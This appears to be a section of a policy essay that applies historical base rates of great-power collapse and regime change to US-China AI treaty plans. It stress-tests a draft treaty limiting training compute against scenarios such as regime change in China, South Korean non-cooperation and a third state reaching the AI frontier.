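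## What the base rates imply for AI plans and forecasts

The diplomats who wrote the Lisbon Protocol had to repair START I after one of its two parties, the Soviet Union, had dissolved. People drafting AI agreements now could prepare for losing a party, but that uses up time and goodwill, so they need some idea of how likely such a loss is and how soon it could happen.

### The five steps with numbers attached

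The argument for building upheaval into AI plans starts from the premise that reorderings are common. On the strict count, 8 of 11 twenty-year windows had one. But the hegemonic shifts and collapses most likely to break an agreement between the two strongest states came in only three crises, which implies about a 24 percent chance of another such crisis in any twenty years.

The second premise, that the next twenty years belong in the same class as those windows, is plausible but unproven. Excluding everything before 1945 changes the estimate only slightly, to 22 percent, but the estimate then depends on the Soviet collapse alone. AI could raise or lower the true rate.

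AI plans vary a great deal in how much they depend on the present great-power order. A treaty that gives the US and China each a veto depends on both governments, while most of Dario Amodei's proposals need only Congress.

The wealth of the United States and China should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that either will collapse, so the claim that nothing known about today outweighs the historical record is false as worded. The estimate should stay above zero, though, because few people foresaw the Soviet collapse.

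A planner should allow for roughly a one-in-four chance that the great-power order breaks within twenty years, though estimates of 10 or 40 percent would also be reasonable.

### Five years or forty

A twenty-year probability is of little use for a three-year plan, but it can be converted to any other period if the yearly risk is constant. The 35 percent estimate for a bipolar order ending within twenty years, which is based on the 46 years the Soviet-American order lasted, works out at about 2 percent a year. The other historical rates can be converted in the same way.

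| Event | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bipolar order ends (one ending in 46 years) | 6% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 58% |
| A great-power crisis (three in 220 years) | 4% | 7% | 13% | 24% | 42% |
| Either of two named great powers collapses | 2% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 20% |

An institution meant to last for decades has to consider whether US-China bipolarity will continue. A company deciding how to test its next few models can mostly ignore that question, as can a government writing export rules that it will revise in two years anyway.

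Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially. They want a much longer one because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent systems safe. Based on the Cold War record, the same two powers have about a 90 percent chance of still being in charge at the end of a five-year pause, and about a 42 percent chance at the end of a forty-year pause.

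Forecasters should make the same adjustment. They can assume that the United States and China still dominate in a scenario set in 2031 without losing much realism. But a treaty between them in 2040 is fourteen years away, and at 2 percent a year there is about a 25 percent chance that the two-power order ends before then. Few scenarios state this risk, which comes on top of any doubt about whether the two countries would sign the treaty.

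### If AI speeds up history

These estimates measure risk in calendar years, which may be the wrong unit. If AI packed twenty years of economic and military change into five, the five-year risk would be 35 percent instead of 10 percent. If AI only doubled the pace, the risk would be about 20 percent.

Nobody knows whether AI will make the great-power order change more often, and the evidence that it affects the rate at all is mostly theoretical. AI could plausibly speed up some causes of upheaval, such as one economy outgrowing another or a new weapon upsetting deterrence. It can't speed up others, such as the aging of leaders. Xi Jinping, who is 73, would be 93 in twenty years.

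A faster pace of change would also shorten the time some plans need to last. Suppose an institution exists to keep things stable until researchers work out how to control advanced AI. If AI lets them do twenty years of research in five, and the balance of power also shifts four times as fast, the institution only has to last five years and is as likely as before to outlive the two-power order. The faster pace would hurt plans with steps that take a fixed amount of calendar time, such as ratifying a treaty or training inspectors.

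A treaty that stopped AI progress would remove most of the reason to expect a speedup, so calendar time would again be a reasonable unit. The objection is therefore much stronger against plans that let AI development continue.

### Odds for each part of the two-power assumption

The assumption of two lasting powers combines five claims, and the historical record offers some evidence on each. The twenty-year ranges below are judgments that start from a count, and others could reasonably move any of them by ten points.

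| Claim | Historical chance of failure | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Both states survive | 11% strict, 22% broad | 88–97% |
| Both regimes survive | About 33% | 60–85% |
| The US and China stay the top two in AI | 18% (polarity) to 35% (bipolar order) | 65–85% |
| The chip allies stay aligned with Washington | About 21%, for treaties alone | 50–70% |
| No third country, company or group can decide the outcome | 27% (new great powers) | 40–70% |

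The safest claim is that China and the United States will both survive as states. The historical figure is the chance that at least one of two average great powers collapses, and these two are less likely than average to break up. Chinese law gives no region the right to secede, more than 90 percent of China's population is Han, and no region of the United States is close to leaving.

At least one great power's regime fell in 8 of the 11 windows, with an average of about six and a half great powers at a time. If each power had the same independent chance of losing its regime, that chance would have to be about 18 percent per window to match this record. The chance that at least one of two countries loses its regime in a window would then be 33 percent.

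Current evidence is mixed. China will almost certainly have to replace Xi within the period, but party regimes usually survive a leader's death. Ryan Hass of Brookings expects Xi to seek a fourth term at next year's party congress, and a fourth term would delay the succession again. Daniel Treisman considers the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States "extremely low," while Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way think a breakdown is probable. A government of the kind Levitsky and Way describe could still keep a treaty.

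No count exists for the top two places in AI, because the current boom in the technology is only about fourteen years old. Changes of polarity are the nearest substitute. The gap behind China is wide. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 credits the United States with 59 notable models, China with 35 and South Korea with 8, according to 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, a Taiwanese news report. American private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. China's was only about 12 times South Korea's, at roughly $1 billion. (These figures leave out state spending, which matters more in China.)

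For the allies that supply chips, their own treaty history with the United States is a better guide than the 64 percent rate of alliance reversals, which covers every relationship that every great power had. The United States has been allied with the Netherlands since 1949, Japan since 1951 and South Korea since 1953, and it had a defense treaty with Taiwan for about 25 years. In those roughly 250 alliance-years, one alliance ended, when Washington canceled the Taiwan treaty. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the three remaining treaties ends within twenty years is 21 percent.

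The estimate in the table is more pessimistic than that, mainly because of Taiwan. Metaculus users put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion within ten years at about 25 percent, and an invasion could end the chip supply even if no ally changed its mind. An ally can also loosen its export rules while keeping its treaty.

The claim about third parties is the weakest. At least one country joined the great powers for the first time in 3 of the 11 windows (Italy in one, Japan and the United States in another, and China in the third). Kagan told Czin and Hass that he expects at least two more great powers, Japan "for sure" and probably Germany. Lind thinks neither is likely to build the necessary forces, and points out that Japan's public debt is 263 percent of its GDP. She is probably right about armies, but a third party in AI doesn't need an army and could be a company. In the Council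 on Foreign Relations survey, 54 percent of the experts expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035.

If the five claims were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be the product of their separate chances. Using the midpoint of each range, that is 0.925 × 0.725 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.55, or about 17 percent.

The claims are not independent, however. A state that breaks up also loses its regime, so the first claim holds whenever the second does. A war over Taiwan could break the chip alliances and bring down a government in the same year. Because failures tend to happen together, the chance that all the claims hold is higher than 17 percent. It can't be higher than the chance of the least likely claim, about 55 percent. An estimate between 25 and 40 percent seems fair.

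Over five years, the same ranges give a 64 percent chance that all five claims hold if the claims are independent, and at most 86 percent if they aren't. So even for a short plan, all five are much less likely to hold together than any one is alone, but few plans need all five.

### Testing a two-party limit on AI training

Suppose that in 2030 the United States and China agree to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Each sends inspectors to the other's data centers, and every decision requires both governments' approval. This is a simplified version of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Three kinds of trouble would test different parts of it.

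**The Communist Party loses power in 2036.** An interim government takes over in Beijing. The treaty still legally binds China, but the new government is preoccupied with other matters. The treaty's institutions would quickly stall. Under the draft, the whole council must agree to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so China's absence could block inspections in Texas as well as in Guizhou. The council's members also pay for the technical body that runs the system.

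Three additions to the treaty would help. Whoever controls a listed data center would take on the obligations attached to it. A reserve would cover a few years of running costs. An empty seat would neither block inspections nor allow the other government to loosen the limits.

The draft already offers asylum to people who report violations, which would be useful in a collapse. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to weapons and technology scientists from the former Soviet Union. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so a program of that size would reach a good share of them.

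Deciding when a seat is empty is the hard part, and Washington would be tempted to declare it empty early. The United Nations is an unreliable judge of this, since it did not give China's seat to Beijing until 1971. A mechanical trigger, such as sixty days without an answer from the agreed contact office, would be crude but harder to abuse.

**South Korea stops cooperating.** SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory in advanced AI chips, so without South Korea's records the inspectors would lose track of how many new chips exist.

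Fear of losing access to foreign models has sped up South Korea's push to build its own, as Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reported in July. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, argue that access to the best models depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government, which temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. A separate program to build a frontier model is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, reports that next year's AI budget is a record 9.4 trillion won. At 1,400 won to the dollar, that is $6.7 billion, more than half of what private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025.

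A training ban agreed in Washington and Beijing would defeat the purpose of that program, and Seoul would want something in return. The obvious offer is guaranteed access to the models the treaty permits, under an agreement that Seoul itself signs. The draft also lets the council invite other countries into its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote, which is a small concession. Tran finds that countries in South Korea's position gain by delaying their commitments, so the offer has to be worth more to Seoul if it commits early.

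**A third state reaches the frontier.** India, for example, might stay outside the treaty and train a model above the limit in 2038. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone today, though several together could keep some freedom of choice. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another jump like that could put a third state at the frontier with little warning, and a review conference every three years would be too infrequent to catch it.

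The draft would respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes. Striking India is not a serious plan, because India has nuclear weapons. It would be better to set terms of entry in advance, including a seat on the council for any state that passes a stated level of computing power. The draft's single limit for all states helps, because it avoids the kind of fixed ratio that drove Japan out of the Washington Naval Treaty. But India would object to letting only American and Chinese inspectors approve large training runs.

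Adding members makes shared control of AI chips less vulnerable to the collapse of one government. Scher and colleagues mention chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments to keep running. With two governments, if both must approve, the collapse of one shuts down the other's chips. If either can approve alone, neither can shut down the other's chips. With five governments, the lock could require approval from any three. If each government has the historical 6 percent chance of collapsing within twenty years, the two-government lock has an 11 percent chance of losing an approver, while the five-government lock has about a 0.2 percent chance of losing three. The second figure is too low because crises cluster, and a government can also withhold approval out of spite, but the advantage of five governments is still very large.

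| Design choice | Regime change in China | South Korea stops cooperating | Third state at the frontier | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations pass to whoever controls the sites | Helps a lot | No effect | No effect | Beijing may take offense |
| Reserve fund for running costs | Helps | No effect | No effect | Money, but not much |
| Separate agreements with chip suppliers | No effect | Helps a lot | Helps: fewer untracked chips | Each supplier can name a price |
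| Equal limits and terms of entry | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a lot | The two leaders share control |
| Chip locks that any three of five can renew | Helps | Helps if Seoul is one of the five | Little effect on outsiders' chips | New hardware and much slower talks |
| Data centers in third countries | Helps: the host can seize them | No effect | No effect | The host gains leverage over both |

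Slower talks would be the largest drawback, because the computing needed to train a given AI ability falls about threefold each year. If a five-party agreement took two years longer than a two-party one, its limits on computing would have to be about nine times tighter to have the same effect.

### The case for planning around two powers anyway

Two governments can reach agreement more easily than five. If each government independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting a given text, two will both accept it 49 percent of the time, and five will all accept it 17 percent of the time. Even with only two governments, START I took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. If the computing needed for a given AI ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would drop almost 20,000-fold in that time.

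The only talks now under way at this level are between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a September summit to hold what they call a Super Intelligence Dialogue by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the same summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun. Asking the two governments to wait for India and South Korea would probably achieve nothing.

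The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for starting with two powers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a committee of eighteen nations. The treaty now has 191 parties, far more than could have drafted it together. A two-party text should therefore leave room for others to join, which is much easier than including them in the negotiations from the start.

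Planning for a rival's collapse can also be reckless. Lind quotes the political scientist Barry Posen's description of bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction", and a clause about what happens when the Communist Party falls is the sort of thing Beijing would overreact to. Worse, American officials who expected a collapse might put off an agreement or push harder to bring the Party down. Lind shows that the usual evidence for a collapse is weak. Fast-growing economies always slow down after they reach middle income, usually to 1 or 2 percent a year, and Japan, South Korea and the nineteenth-century United States all had financial crises on their way to becoming rich.

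This objection should change how the clauses are written and who drafts them. A rule about "any government that controls a listed site" applies to both countries, and Americans have no reason to find it insulting, since their own country split in 1861. Technical staff can work out the wording quietly. But if Beijing still refused, it would be foolish to lose a five-year agreement over a clause with perhaps a 3 percent chance of being needed in that time.

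The most serious objection is that specific knowledge of the present should outweigh the record of eleven windows. A 24 percent chance of a crisis within twenty years is odds of about one to three. Lowering that to 5 percent requires evidence that is six times as likely if the order will last as if it will break. Very few facts about world politics are that informative. China's nuclear weapons, secure borders and long-ruling party are not, because the Soviet Union had all three in 1980.

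In Philip Tetlock's study, expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Experts can check who has computing power and where the chip factories are, much as they can with nuclear programs, so a confident expert forecast that no third country will rival China in AI by 2030 deserves a lot of weight. Whether a regime will last until 2046 is more like a question about borders, so expert confidence deserves less weight there.

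Some planners don't settle on one forecast. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios for countries that can't control which one occurs. The United States and China have more influence over the outcome, but they couldn't control it much better over the life of a treaty drafted in 2027 to last until the 2060s.
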